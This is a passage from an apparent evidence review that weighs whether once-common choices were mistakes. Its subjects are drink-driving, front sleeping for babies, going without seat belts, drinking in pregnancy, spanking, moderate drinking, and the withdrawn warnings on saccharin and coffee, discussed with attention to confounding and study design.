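The dip also disappeared in the California and Florida study after adjustment for drinking habits, age and other traits, and for drivers who fled the scene. Adjusting for age and sex alone is not enough, since the Virginia Beach estimates did that and still put the crash risk at an alcohol level of 0.01 at about half that of a sober driver. Krüger and colleagues traced another part of the dip to Borkenstein's method, which assumed that drivers involved in crashes they had not caused drank as much as drivers in general, an assumption that did not hold in Germany.

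### Britain's breath-test law

The 1967 Act was an unusually good test of whether harm would fall if people stopped drinking and driving. It introduced a fixed alcohol limit and the power to demand a breath test. The penalty, a year's loss of the driving licence, had not changed since 1962, and Parliament passed no other major road-safety law at about the same time.

Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights, adjusted for the season by Ross, fell by 66 per cent between September and October 1967. They hardly changed during weekday commuting hours, when few drivers have been drinking. People drove as many miles and bought as much alcohol as before, but they drank and drove on the same evening less often. By January the share of drivers who admitted to drinking and driving had fallen from 60 to 48 per cent, and the share of pub drinkers who went home by car had fallen from 49 to 37 per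 cent. According to Science Serving Society, a traffic-safety researcher's website, the fall in casualties was one of the largest that any road-safety measure has produced.

Bennett and Westwick, in *Report on a study of Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967*, record a rival view that a government advertising campaign just before the Act deserves some of the credit. The distinction matters to anyone choosing between laws and advertisements, but much less to the verdict on drink-driving, because in either case people drove drunk less often and fewer of them died.

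The improvement did not last. Among drivers killed in crashes, 32 per cent were over the limit in 1967 before the Act, 20 per cent in 1968 and 38 per cent in 1975. Ross thought that the publicity had led drivers to expect to be caught, and that they slowly learned otherwise. In 1970 the police gave about one breath test for every two million miles driven.

Events in Cheshire fit this explanation. In July 1975 the chief constable quietly raised the number of night-time tests from 31 to 284 in a week, and serious crashes did not fall. When he repeated the exercise in September, the protests made it front-page news locally, and serious crashes fell sharply.

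The law's effect wore off, which was disappointing as policy but strengthens the evidence that drink-driving caused casualties. Casualties in the main drinking hours fell when drivers stopped drinking and rose when they started again. A steady trend, such as better roads, could not have produced both changes.

Ross found no such fall after Norway passed a similar law in 1936 and Sweden did so in 1941. But those laws received little publicity, and there were so few cars on the roads that the statistics were too crude to show much, so his finding is only weak evidence that such laws do not work.

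### American campaigns and lower limits

In the United States, the pressure came largely from victims' families. Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) in California in 1980, after a driver with previous drink-driving convictions killed her daughter. Campaigners demanded heavier penalties, a drinking age of 21 and lower blood-alcohol limits. In the late 1990s, only 16 states and the capital had a limit of 0.08. Congress then threatened to withhold road funds from the other states, and by 2004 all of them had adopted it. AAAM (2016), an association of road-injury specialists, reports that American studies linked lowering the limit from 0.10 to 0.08 with falls of 5 to 16 per cent in alcohol-related crashes, deaths or injuries.

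Laws, campaigns and a higher drinking age were introduced over the same period, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. But Americans clearly changed their behaviour. Researchers have stopped drivers at random on weekend nights since the 1970s and asked them for breath samples. In 1973 about 7.5 per cent had a BAC of 0.08 or more, and in 2007 2.2 per cent did. Safer cars cannot explain this fall, because the surveys measure drivers' alcohol levels rather than deaths.

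### Fewer drunk drivers or safer cars?

In Great Britain, 1,640 people died in drink-drive collisions in 1979, the first year of official figures, according to eDriving's *UK drink driving law turns 50*. The latest estimate, in the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, drink-drive collisions* (2026), is 220 deaths in 2024, with a margin of error from 190 to 250. This 87 per cent fall is hard to interpret because other road deaths also fell steeply as cars, roads and emergency medicine improved and more people wore seat belts.

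Drink-drive deaths made up 25.9 per cent of all road deaths in 1979 and 13.6 per cent in 2024. It follows that deaths in other collisions fell from about 4,690 to about 1,400, which is 30 per cent of the earlier figure. If drink-drive deaths had fallen in the same proportion, there would have been about 490 of them in 2024. The actual figure was 45 per cent of that:

1,640 × 0.30 × 0.45 ≈ 220.

The 0.30 reflects everything that made the roads safer for all users, and the 0.45 reflects an extra fall specific to drink-driving. General improvements therefore reduced these deaths more than changes in drinking and driving, but those changes still more than halved the deaths that would otherwise have remained. Their effect may have been even larger, because the calculation assumes that safer cars protected drunk drivers as well as sober ones, and drunk drivers may have benefited less if they wore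 seat belts less often.

Drink-drive deaths fell faster than road deaths overall, and nearly all of that extra fall came in the 1980s. By 1989 the drink-drive share of road deaths was down to 15 per cent, and it has since stayed between 12 and 18 per cent. Over the whole period, collisions involving drink fell by 78 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for all collisions.

This timing suggests that British drivers changed their habits for good only some years after the first limit. Snortum (1990), in *Drinking-Driving Compliance in Great Britain*, distinguishes two ways the law can work, as a threat and as a "moral eye-opener". The threat faded within a few years of 1967, so a change in what people thought acceptable more likely explains a fall that has lasted more than three decades, though penalties and testing also became stricter.

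### Gusfield and the "killer drunk"

The American sociologist Joseph Gusfield thought the new consensus owed less to evidence than its supporters believed. In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), he argued that the "killer drunk" was partly a social construction. Every fatal crash has many causes, including the car, the road, the speed of the ambulance and the lack of a late bus from the bar. In his view, researchers, officials and journalists had singled out the drinker's bad character as the explanation. He argued that they had also turned tentative findings into certainties, and so came to treat crashes in which someone had been drinking as crashes caused by drink.

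Official British figures for drink-driving still include every collision in which a driver was over the limit, whether or not the alcohol contributed to it. If a sober driver runs into a drunk driver who is waiting at a red light, the collision is counted.

The comparison groups make it possible to estimate how far counts of crashes caused by drinking drivers overstate the number due to alcohol. In the German data, the roadside survey included 8,438 sober drivers, and sober drivers had caused 1,638 crashes, or 0.194 for each one surveyed. The survey also found 40 drivers with BACs between 0.06 and 0.08. At the sober rate, drivers in that range would have caused about 8 crashes, but the police recorded 27, so alcohol accounts for about 19. Adding up the results for all levels of alcohol, Krüger and colleagues attributed 213 of the 330 crashes caused by drinking drivers to alcohol. The other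 117, more than a third, would probably have happened anyway. For drivers above 0.08, alcohol explained over 80 per cent of the crashes they caused.

Drinking and crashing may share a cause. Ross mentioned youth and depression, and recklessness is another possibility. But recklessness probably does not explain a 25-fold risk of crashing at a blood alcohol level of 0.15. By Cornfield's argument against Fisher, it could do so only if fewer than one in 25 of the sober drivers on the same road at the same hour were reckless, and recklessness is probably more common than that.

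Gusfield's other point still holds, because the risk data show that alcohol causes crashes but not that arresting drinkers is a better remedy than running night buses or building stronger cars. The British figures partly support him, since measures that protected everyone saved more lives than the decline in drink-driving. The verdict that driving drunk is a dangerous mistake doesn't require drunk drivers to be the main cause of road deaths.

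### Where the verdict becomes uncertain

The evidence that alcohol raises crash risk is overwhelming at a blood alcohol concentration (BAC) of 0.15 but open to argument at 0.05. In Virginia Beach, 95 drivers in crashes and 26 comparison drivers had BACs of 0.08 or more, while 18 drivers in crashes and 23 comparison drivers had BACs between 0.05 and 0.08. Because the comparison group was twice as large, the figures for the lower range still suggest that crash risk was higher by a factor of about 1.6, but with so few drivers the true factor could be anywhere from slightly below 1 to about 3. The published estimate of 2.1 at 0.05 comes from a smooth curve fitted to the data for all drivers, so it depends partly on drivers with much higher BACs.

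Hidden traits are also harder to rule out when the risk only doubles. Suppose one sober driver in ten is reckless and has five times the normal risk. By Cornfield's formula, 45 per cent of the drivers at 0.05 would have to be reckless to explain a doubling, which is high but not impossible. Laboratory experiments help because the researchers decide who drinks. According to AAAM, these experiments show that most people are significantly impaired at 0.05. But they measure skills such as tracking and steering, and an impaired driver who knows he has been drinking may slow down.

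Even if driving at 0.05 is dangerous, a lower limit may not save many lives. Krüger and colleagues calculated that drivers below 0.08 caused only about 4 per cent of the crashes due to alcohol in Germany. Supporters of a lower limit reply that it also deters heavier drinkers. AAA's *0.05 BAC Per Se* (2026), a campaign brief from the American motoring association, makes this argument and estimates that a national limit of 0.05 could save 1,302 lives.

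Evidence from places that have lowered the limit to 0.05 is mixed. At the end of 2018, Utah became the first American state to do so. NHTSA's evaluation, published in 2022, found that fatal crashes per mile fell by 19.8 per cent there between 2016 and 2019, compared with 5.6 per cent in the rest of the country. However, Utah has only a few hundred fatal crashes a year, and the figure includes those that did not involve alcohol. Scotland cut its limit from 0.08 to 0.05 in December 2014. In 2019 Haghpanahan and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that accidents there had not fallen relative to England and Wales. Transport Scotland's *Drink-drive collisions and casualties* shows that drink-drive deaths fell from about 20 in 2013 to about 10 in 2023, while serious casualties rose from about 70 to about 120. These figures do not show whether the lower limit worked, because drivers between 0.05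 and 0.08 counted as drink-drivers only after the change.

Even so, governments are moving towards lower limits. Salisbury (2026), in *Drink-Drive deaths fall to historic low but progress is slowing*, reported in July that British ministers were considering 0.05 for England and Wales. In the same month, Singapore's government introduced a Bill to cut its limit from 0.08 to 0.03. According to Sun (2026), in *Lower alcohol limits, jail for first-time drink-driving offenders proposed*, the ministry responsible said that no number of drinks before driving is "safe". That may be true, but by the same standard, driving while slightly tired isn't safe either. A government can reasonably choose a cautious limit that is simple to enforce, but that doesn't show that everyone just above it is making a serious mistake.

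A verdict on a behaviour that comes in degrees needs to specify the level it applies to. A coder assessing the claim "drink-driving is a mistake" has to judge it separately for a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.15% and one at 0.05%.

### Harm to other people

Whether smoking is a mistake depends largely on what smokers themselves want, because they bear most of the harm. Drink-driving cannot be judged in the same way. Ross describes its benefits as cheap, convenient transport that fits in with a normal social life, and for any one journey these benefits may well outweigh the danger to the driver.

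Suppose, using invented figures, that a sober driver has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone else on the way home, and that a blood alcohol level of 0.15 makes that 25 times as likely. The drunk driver's chance is still only 1 in 400,000, so he will almost certainly get home safely, and after years of doing so he may have nothing to regret. But if drivers make 100 million such journeys in a year, they kill about 250 people, 240 of whom would have lived if the drivers had been sober. Surveys of regret were useful evidence about smokers, but a survey of drunk drivers would mostly record the views of people who happened not to have killed anyone.

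Of the 10,497 people who died in American crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or above in 2016, about six in ten were the drinking drivers themselves. The rest were passengers, people in other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Such crashes accounted for 17 per cent of road deaths among children aged 14 and under, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts* (2017).

When others bear the harm, step 3 of the procedure is to ask whether they would have agreed to it if they had known the facts. People accept some risk from each other's driving because nearly everyone benefits from being able to drive. Those who like a glass of wine with dinner might also accept the slightly higher risk from drivers at a blood alcohol level of 0.05, in return for being free to drive at that level themselves. Non-drinkers and children would get nothing in return. It is hard to imagine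 anyone agreeing to the same exchange at 0.15, since even heavy drinkers would have to share the road with all the others.

Singapore's ministry says that nobody drinks and drives by accident, which would mean that every drink-driver disregards others. But Snortum, writing about Britain, notes that beer drinkers tend to underestimate how strong their drinks are, so some drivers over the limit don't realise how much alcohol they have drunk. Others know and drive anyway, and the verdict on them may rest entirely on the interests of the people they endanger.

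On the coding sheet, the verdict against driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or above is vindicated. The risk is large, no hidden trait of the drivers plausibly explains it, and casualties fell when drivers changed their behaviour. The verdict is unsettled for levels between 0.05 and 0.08. The evidence there leans towards real harm, but a hidden trait could still explain the higher risk, and lower limits have had mixed results.

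## Other accepted choices later judged harmful

Few verdicts have as much evidence behind them as those on smoking and drunk driving. The coding sheet gives more varied results for five other habits: putting babies to sleep on their fronts, travelling without a seat belt, drinking in pregnancy, hitting children as discipline, and moderate drinking. These five are a deliberate mix of strong and weak cases, so the share of verdicts vindicated among them doesn't show how often such verdicts are right in general.

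### Putting babies to sleep on their fronts

Parents who laid their babies face down in the 1970s were often following expert advice. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 83 books and pamphlets on baby care available in Britain between 1940 and 2002. Until the mid-1950s nearly all of them favoured the back or the side, but from 1954 to 1988 a substantial share recommended the front. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended the back in the 1955 edition of his famous manual and the front in the 1956 edition. He later explained that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might flatten one side of its head, but nobody had tested whether front sleeping was safer.

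An earlier warning came in 1944, when a New York pathologist named Abramson noticed that two-thirds of the babies thought to have suffocated were lying face down, although most babies then slept in other positions. A campaign against front sleeping began but soon ended. The paediatrician Woolley had covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under a rubber sheet. He also complained that talk of suffocation made parents feel guilty.

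Doctors now call the sudden, unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS). By 1970 two studies had compared babies who died this way with healthy ones. Nobody pooled the two studies at the time, but Gilbert and colleagues later did and found that the odds of SIDS were 2.93 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. One of the original researchers doubted his own result because it held for babies' usual sleeping position but not for the position in which their parents found them. Another researcher reported that 85 per cent of American victims were face down and said this was normal in the community, but he gave no figures for healthy babies. No further study of sleeping position came out until 1986, although several teams had collected the data.

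Gilbert and colleagues conclude that a systematic review in 1970 would have exposed the danger. This is slightly overstated, because the margin of error ran from 1.15 to 7.47, and a careful coder in 1970 would have recorded the verdict as unsettled. But the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts had no good evidence behind it, and turning a baby over takes almost no effort. Hill's view that slight evidence can justify an easy precaution would have been reason enough to withdraw the advice.

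The advice also made its own harm harder to see. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect. Suppose front sleeping triples every baby's risk, and that among babies on their backs, 1 in 1,000 dies in low-risk families and 3 in 1,000 in high-risk ones. While experts recommend the front, low-risk families are more likely to comply. If they make up 80 per cent of the families using the front and 40 per cent of those using the back, the death rates are

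front: 3 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3) = 4.2 per 1,000

back: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 per 1,000.

The risk seems to be only 1.9 times as high. If the advice reverses and the families swap places, the rates become 6.6 and 1.4, and the same threefold risk looks nearly fivefold. The real studies show this pattern, with a pooled odds ratio of 2.95 in those from before the advice changed and 6.91 in later ones.

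Larger studies removed the remaining doubt. In Avon, in the west of England, 93 per cent of the babies who died in the late 1980s had usually slept on their fronts, compared with 58 per cent of healthy babies of the same age and area. Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026) cites a later analysis of 20 European regions that found a 13-fold risk for babies who slept on their fronts. From the early 1990s governments told parents to put babies to sleep on their backs, and SIDS fell by 50 to 70 per cent in many countries. In Britain it fell from 2 deaths per 1,000 births in 1989 to about 0.3 today. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that about 11,000 fewer babies would have died in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991 if the rate had been as low as it was just after the campaign.

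The best objection is that doctors may have started attributing some of these deaths to other causes. *The changing concept of sudden infant death syndrome* (2005) accepts that this may account for part of the more recent American decline. But it doesn't explain well the steep falls of the early 1990s, which happened in one country after another as parents began putting babies to sleep on their backs. Spock's worries turned out to matter little. The Lullaby Trust describes a study of 111 babies in which those on their backs still brought up milk but had no serious breathing trouble. Flattened heads became about twice as common, but they usually correct themselves.

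Almost every parent wants above all for their baby to live. Parents who put their baby to sleep on its front because they wrongly believed this was safer were therefore mistaken by their own standards, and the later verdict against their choice is right.

### Travelling without a seat belt

Few Americans used even a lap belt in 1960, according to NHTSA, and by 2012 belt use had reached 86 per cent. *Seat belts*, from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, reports that lap and shoulder belts cut the risk of death by 45 per cent for people in the front seats of cars and by 60 per cent in larger vehicles such as vans and pickups.

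These figures come from comparing belted and unbelted people in crashes, which can overstate the benefit of belts if unbelted survivors lie about wearing one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 unbelted drivers die in crashes, compared with 11 of 1,000 belted drivers, so that belts cut the risk of death by 45 per cent. If 200 of the unbelted survivors tell the police they were wearing a belt, the records will show 20 deaths among 800 unbelted drivers and 11 among 1,200 belted ones, and belts will seem to cut the risk by 63 per cent. NHTSA has found such over-reporting by checking crash records against the electronic recorders in cars, but it does not yet have enough recordings to recalculate its estimate for fatal crashes.

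The economist Sam Peltzman objected in 1975 that drivers who feel safer take more risks, so safety equipment saves people inside cars but endangers people outside them. If a belt leaves a driver with 55 per cent of his former risk in a crash, however, he would have to crash about 1.8 times as often (1/0.55) to cancel the benefit. A driver who crashed 10 per cent more often would still be about 40 per cent safer. Pedestrians would face the full 10 per cent increase, because the driver's belt doesn't protect them.

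Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested the idea in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) by comparing American states as belt use rose. Total road deaths fell, though by less than official estimates implied, and they found no significant sign that belted drivers had become more careless. This is better evidence than NHTSA's running total of lives saved, which IIHS puts at 457,578. NHTSA calculates that total by assuming that belts work as well as its crash comparisons suggest, so the total can't be used to test that assumption.

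People mostly objected to being forced to wear seat belts. New American cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in front had buckled up, and drivers disliked this so much that Congress outlawed the requirement within the year. Someone can oppose a belt law and still think it foolish to travel unbelted. Some people believed that a belt would trap them in a burning car or that they would do better to be thrown clear, and they were wrong about the odds. Others just didn't bother. A few may prefer the risk to wearing a belt, but buckling up takes seconds and interferes with very little that anyone wants from a car journey, so the verdict that travelling unbelted was a mistake is right.

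### Drinking in pregnancy

Drinking in early pregnancy has been normal in many countries. *A Prospective Cohort Study of Alcohol Exposure in Early and Late Pregnancy* cites an Irish finding that 81 per cent of women drank around the time they conceived. Some doctors once gave alcohol by drip to delay premature labour.

According to *Women's views on moderate and low alcohol consumption*, researchers had documented the effects of maternal alcoholism since the late 1950s, but most doctors recognised them only in the 1970s. Paul Lemoine and colleagues described 127 affected children of alcoholic parents in France in 1968. In 1973 American doctors described eight unrelated children from three ethnic groups, all with alcoholic mothers. The children were small, developed slowly and had similar unusual facial features. Doctors named the condition foetal alcohol syndrome.

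Alcoholic mothers are often poor and badly nourished, and this, rather than alcohol, could in principle have harmed their children. But poverty without alcohol does not produce this pattern of features, and experimenters later produced similar features in mice by giving alcohol to well-fed mothers early in pregnancy. There are no good figures on whether the syndrome became rarer as women drank less, so the coding rules require high certainty that the harm is real. The distinctive pattern and the animal experiments provide that certainty, so the verdict on heavy drinking is vindicated.

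The effects of drinking a glass or two a week during pregnancy are much less certain. In *Low alcohol consumption and pregnancy and childhood outcomes*, Mamluk, Edwards and colleagues found only 26 studies comparing women who drank nothing with women who drank up to 32 grams of alcohol a week, or four British units. The light drinkers had 1.08 times the odds of having an unusually small baby, with a margin of error from 1.02 to 1.14. They had 1.10 times the odds of a premature birth, but that margin of error included no effect.

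Cornfield's formula implies that an ordinary hidden trait could produce a ratio of 1.08. If the trait doubled the risk and 20 per cent of the abstainers had it, about 30 per cent of the light drinkers would need to have it. The researchers adjusted for the traits they knew about, but a difference of that size could easily remain after this adjustment. Where light drinkers are richer and healthier than abstainers, those advantages could instead hide a real harm.

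Two British studies tried to get round this problem and reached different answers:

- *Effect of Prenatal Alcohol Exposure on Childhood Academic Outcomes* compared mothers' drinking with fathers' drinking in 7,062 families. A father's beer cannot reach the womb, so if his drinking predicts his child's test scores as well as the mother's does, the family's circumstances are the likelier cause. Children whose mothers drank up to a unit a day did no worse at 11.
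- *Alcohol Exposure In Utero and Child Academic Achievement* used a genetic difference that makes some women drink less. Its estimates pointed to lower school scores even at 1 to 5 units a week, but some of them were very imprecise.

Official advice used to differ as well. Ireland and the United States told pregnant women to avoid alcohol, while British guidance allowed one or two units once or twice a week. Britain has since begun advising abstinence too. Mamluk and colleagues think this advice is reasonable as a precaution, provided women hear how little evidence there is. One expert quoted by Science Media Centre (2017) objected to telling women to abstain completely and thought they should have the facts instead. Both positions would have doctors admit that nobody has clearly shown harm at this level, so the verdict on light drinking is unsettled.

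### Hitting children as discipline

*The Strength of the Causal Evidence Against Physical Punishment of Children* (Gershoff, Goodman and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 80 per cent of American parents spank their children. By 2018, 53 countries had banned all physical punishment. The view that spanking is harmful is therefore well established in much of Europe, but in the United States it is held mainly by professionals. Even among 843 American psychologists surveyed in 2016, nearly 30 per cent did not agree that spanking harms children.

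Critics argue that ordinary spanking makes children worse off even when it doesn't injure them. Gershoff and colleagues rely mainly on a 2016 meta-analysis covering 160,927 children. On outcomes such as aggression, mental health and school performance, children whose parents spanked them more did worse than those whose parents spanked them less, by an average of 0.33 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average child in the more-spanked group did worse than about 63 per cent of the less-spanked group. All but one of the 111 separate results pointed towards harm.

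The psychologist Robert Larzelere has argued for decades that spanking is linked to bad outcomes at least partly because parents spank difficult children more. Similarly, people who have been in hospital have worse health than people who haven't, because doctors send sick people there. Scientific American reports his finding that grounding and even psychotherapy show similar links to bad outcomes, though few people would conclude that therapy makes children delinquent.

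Gershoff and colleagues answer with studies that measured children's behaviour before and after the spanking. Nine such studies found that spanked children's behaviour got worse over time. Another study matched 2,479 children whose parents had never spanked them with 9,479 whose parents had, on 38 characteristics, including earlier behaviour. Teachers reported more aggression and defiance in the spanked group one and two years later.

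In 2024 Larzelere, Gunnoe and colleagues combined studies of this kind in *Resolving the Contradictory Conclusions from Three Reviews of Controlled Longitudinal Studies*. According to PsyPost's *Does spanking harm child development?*, spanking explained 0.64 per cent of the variation in aggression and defiance once they allowed for earlier behaviour. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.08. If half the children were spanked, the gap would be about 0.16 standard deviations, or half the size of the original gap. When they analysed changes in behaviour instead, spanking seemed to help, but by an even smaller amount.

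The two methods are biased in opposite directions. Suppose two boys each score 60 for bad behaviour today. One usually scores 70 and is having a good week, while the other usually scores 50 and is having a bad one. Next year they will probably be back at 70 and 50. Parents are more likely to spank the first boy, so in a study that matches the boys on today's score, the existing gap between them will look like harm from spanking. In a study of changes, spanking will look helpful if parents spank most during bad spells, since those tend to pass anyway. The true average effect on behaviour could be a small harm or nothing.

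Experiments could determine whether spanking causes harm, but hardly any exist. In four trials between 1981 and 1990, when children aged two to six left a time-out chair too early, their mothers either spanked them or used another method to keep them there. *Researchers find major flaws in the historical clinical trials* (Dolan, 2026) describes a reanalysis by Leslie Atkinson and colleagues, who found no significant advantage for spanking over the alternatives. The trials included only 68 mothers and children, so they could have missed a real difference. In the 1981 trial, the spanked children had also spent longer in the chair, which may be why they cooperated. Atkinson considers it undetermined whether spanking causes the long-term problems associated with it.

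Later trials offered parents programmes that taught other ways to discipline. Parents spanked less and their children behaved better, which Gershoff and colleagues count as evidence that spanking causes behaviour problems. But the programmes also taught parents to praise, plan and stay calm, and any of those could have improved the children's behaviour.

Larzelere agrees with his critics that frequent or severe punishment does harm. He also accepts that briefly shutting a child in a room worked as well as spanking in the old trials, though the researchers who ran those trials questioned whether rooms at home would be as suitable. If they are, a parent who never spanks gives up little, which is a good reason to avoid spanking while the evidence is incomplete. Many people also believe that hitting a child is wrong whatever its effects, and no study of behaviour can test that belief. Whether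 ordinary spanking does lasting harm is still unsettled.

### Moderate drinking and the heart

For many years doctors thought that a drink or two a day protected the heart. Repeated studies found that moderate drinkers died at lower rates than both heavy drinkers and non-drinkers. A graph of death rates against drinking is therefore shaped like a J.

Part of the dip comes from who was in the comparison group. *Alcohol Consumption and Mortality in Japan* explains that most earlier studies counted former drinkers as non-drinkers, although many had quit because they were ill. *Trajectories of alcohol consumption in relation to all-cause mortality*, a study of people with heart disease, shows how much this affects the results.

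| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable moderate drinkers | 704 | 192 | 27.3% |
| Long-term abstainers | 203 | 63 | 31.0% |
| Former drinkers | 82 | 35 | 42.7% |
| Abstainers and former drinkers together | 285 | 98 | 34.4% |

Long-term abstainers were 14 per cent more likely to die than moderate drinkers. Counting former drinkers as abstainers raises the gap to 26 per cent. The 14 per cent gap may be due to chance or to other differences between the groups, since it was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, health and habits.

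*Association Between Daily Alcohol Intake and Risk of All-Cause Mortality* (Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues, 2023) combined 107 studies of more than 4.8 million people. After adjustment for weaknesses in the studies, people who drank less than 25 grams of alcohol a day, about two Canadian standard drinks, had no significantly lower risk of death than lifetime non-drinkers. The risk was clearly higher for women who drank at least 25 grams a day and men who drank at least 45.

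Researchers can also check this using genes. Many people in East Asia inherit variants that make alcohol unpleasant, so they drink less. Illness and wealth don't affect who has these variants, so comparing people with and without them avoids much of the bias that former drinkers introduce. *Alcohol intake and cause-specific mortality* (2023) followed 512,000 Chinese adults and applied this method to the smaller group whose genes had been tested. Deaths among men followed the usual J shape when the researchers used the men's own reports of their drinking, but rose steadily with alcohol when they predicted drinking from genes. Kiran Biddinger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about heart disease in 2022, using British data. They also found that light drinkers smoked less, exercised more and weighed less than abstainers, which would explain much of their apparent advantage.

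Genetic studies also have limits, because the variants change how the body breaks alcohol down as well as how much people drink, and comparing broad groups could miss a small dip in risk. The strongest evidence for a benefit from moderate drinking is a review for the American government by the National Academies, which found lower death rates among moderate drinkers than among people who had never drunk. Counting former drinkers as non-drinkers cannot explain that result, but wealth and healthy habits still might.

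The dispute has affected official advice. Throughout 2025, American guidelines told people who didn't drink not to start, and set a limit of two drinks a day for men and one for women. New guidelines in January 2026 dropped the limits and advised only "less alcohol for better overall health". AASLD (2026), an association of liver specialists, objected. A second study, commissioned by the previous administration, came out independently in June. ABC News' *US guidelines didn't feature drinking risks found in gov't commissioned study* (2026) reports that the study found that risks rise from one drink a day and that no amount lowers the risk of death. Its researchers wanted the government to recommend no more than one drink a day. A congressional committee accused them of bias.

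The belief that wine is good for the heart has lost most of its support, but that doesn't settle whether moderate drinking is a mistake. Someone who doesn't much like wine but has a glass with dinner because a doctor once recommended it is probably making a mistake by his own standards. Someone who enjoys it may reasonably accept a risk so small that studies of millions of people have produced conflicting results on whether it exists.

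### What separates the vindicated cases

| Choice | Harm shown | Best rival explanation | Did harm fall? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies sleeping on their fronts | About 7 times the odds of SIDS in later studies | Deaths given other names: refuted | Yes | Vindicated |
| No seat belt | About 1.8 times the risk of death in a crash | Misreported belt use, riskier driving: refuted | Yes | Vindicated |
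| Heavy drinking in pregnancy | A distinctive and severe syndrome | Poverty and poor diet: refuted | No usable comparison | Vindicated |
| Light drinking in pregnancy | 1.08 times the odds of a small baby | Differences between the mothers: open | No usable comparison | Unsettled |
| Ordinary spanking | 0.33 standard deviations, at most half that after adjustment | Difficult children get spanked more: open | No usable comparison | Unsettled |
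| Moderate drinking | No clear effect below 25 g a day | Differences between drinkers and abstainers: open | No usable comparison | Unsettled |

In all three cases where the verdict proved right, researchers could count deaths or recognise a specific condition, and the effect was too large for a plausible hidden difference to explain. People also had little reason to defend the behaviour once they knew the facts, because they gave up nothing important by turning a baby over or fastening a seat belt. Heavy drinking in pregnancy is a partial exception, since a woman dependent on alcohol may know the danger and be unable to stop. In the unsettled cases, the effects are so small that ordinary differences between families or drinkers could produce or hide them.

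The longest delay came from expert advice rather than public ignorance. Parents learned from doctors' books to put babies to sleep on their fronts, and those who kept to the older habit of putting them on their backs protected them better than those who followed the books. Doctors were also slow to accept that alcohol can harm a foetus, and researchers were the first to credit moderate drinking with protecting the heart. Experts were right about seat belts early on, but the public resisted.

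## Verdicts of "mistake" that were later withdrawn

Health authorities once warned people about saccharin and coffee, told parents to keep peanuts away from babies, and put their strongest warning on hormone treatment for the menopause. They have since withdrawn or cut back all four warnings. Other verdicts, such as those against homosexuality and left-handedness, rested mainly on disapproval. Nearly all of these verdicts would have failed the coding sheet's criteria at the time, except the warning about hormone treatment, which came from a large randomised trial.

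### Saccharin

Diabetics had used the sweetener saccharin for decades when a Canadian study in 1977 found extra bladder tumours in male rats that ate it. The American Council on Science and Health, a group that campaigns against what it considers baseless scares, says this triggered the Delaney Clause. That law required the FDA to ban any synthetic food chemical shown to cause cancer in laboratory animals, whatever the dose. The FDA proposed a ban, but Congress let saccharin stay on sale if foods containing it carried a warning, according to the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group. In 1981 government scientists listed saccharin as "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer in people.

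The National Institutes of Health put the rats' saccharin doses at 5 to 7.5 per cent of their diet. Someone who eats 500 grams of food a day by dry weight would need 25 grams of saccharin to match the lower dose, and that much is as sweet as 5 to 12.5 kilograms of sugar. Toxicologists use such high doses because a test on 100 rats would almost certainly miss a cancer risk of one animal in 10,000. They then assume that smaller amounts do proportionally less harm.

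That assumption fails if the damage begins only above a certain dose, as it seems to with saccharin. The National Toxicology Program's *Substances Delisted from the Report on Carcinogens* describes how the tumours arise:

1. Large amounts of sodium saccharin increase the volume of a rat's urine and the sodium in it, while its acidity stays low.
2. Crystals or other solids form in the urine. Male rats also pass a lot of protein, which may be why they get most of the tumours.
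3. The solids damage the lining of the bladder.
4. Cells in the lining multiply to replace the damaged ones, and over about two years some become cancerous.

Human urine is different enough that scientists don't expect this to happen in people. Unlike many cancer-causing chemicals, saccharin also doesn't bind to DNA.

The evidence from people was already reassuring before the proposed ban. In 1975 Bruce Armstrong and the smoking researcher Richard Doll found no more bladder cancer among diabetics than in the general population, although diabetics presumably used more sweetener. Later case-control studies found no overall link between sweetener and bladder cancer. A few found one in particular subgroups, but the subgroups were small, and a researcher who checks 20 subgroups should expect about one such result by chance.

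Removing saccharin from the list was still controversial. An industry body had asked for the review, and in 1997 the National Toxicology Program's outside advisers voted 4–3 against removal, according to the Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*. The programme removed saccharin in 2000, and the warning label was dropped soon afterwards. The programme accepts that heavy users may still face a small risk.

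The warning was wrong about saccharin as people actually use it, so the verdict that using it was a mistake is overturned. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner review 88 alleged false alarms and count saccharin among the few genuine ones. The original warning may still have been prudent. The official whose institute took saccharin off the U.S. list of carcinogens called the original listing "a prudent, protective step" in the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*.

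### Coffee

In 1981 Brian MacMahon and colleagues at Harvard reported that coffee drinkers had more cancer of the pancreas. They had compared cancer patients with other patients of the same doctors, many of whom had stomach or bowel trouble and had probably cut down on coffee because of it. Suppose 80 per cent of people normally drink coffee, including those who get the cancer, but only 65 per cent of the comparison patients still do. The odds ratio is then

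(0.80/0.20) / (0.65/0.35) ≈ 2.2,

so coffee seems to double the risk without having any effect. Later studies did not bear out the link.

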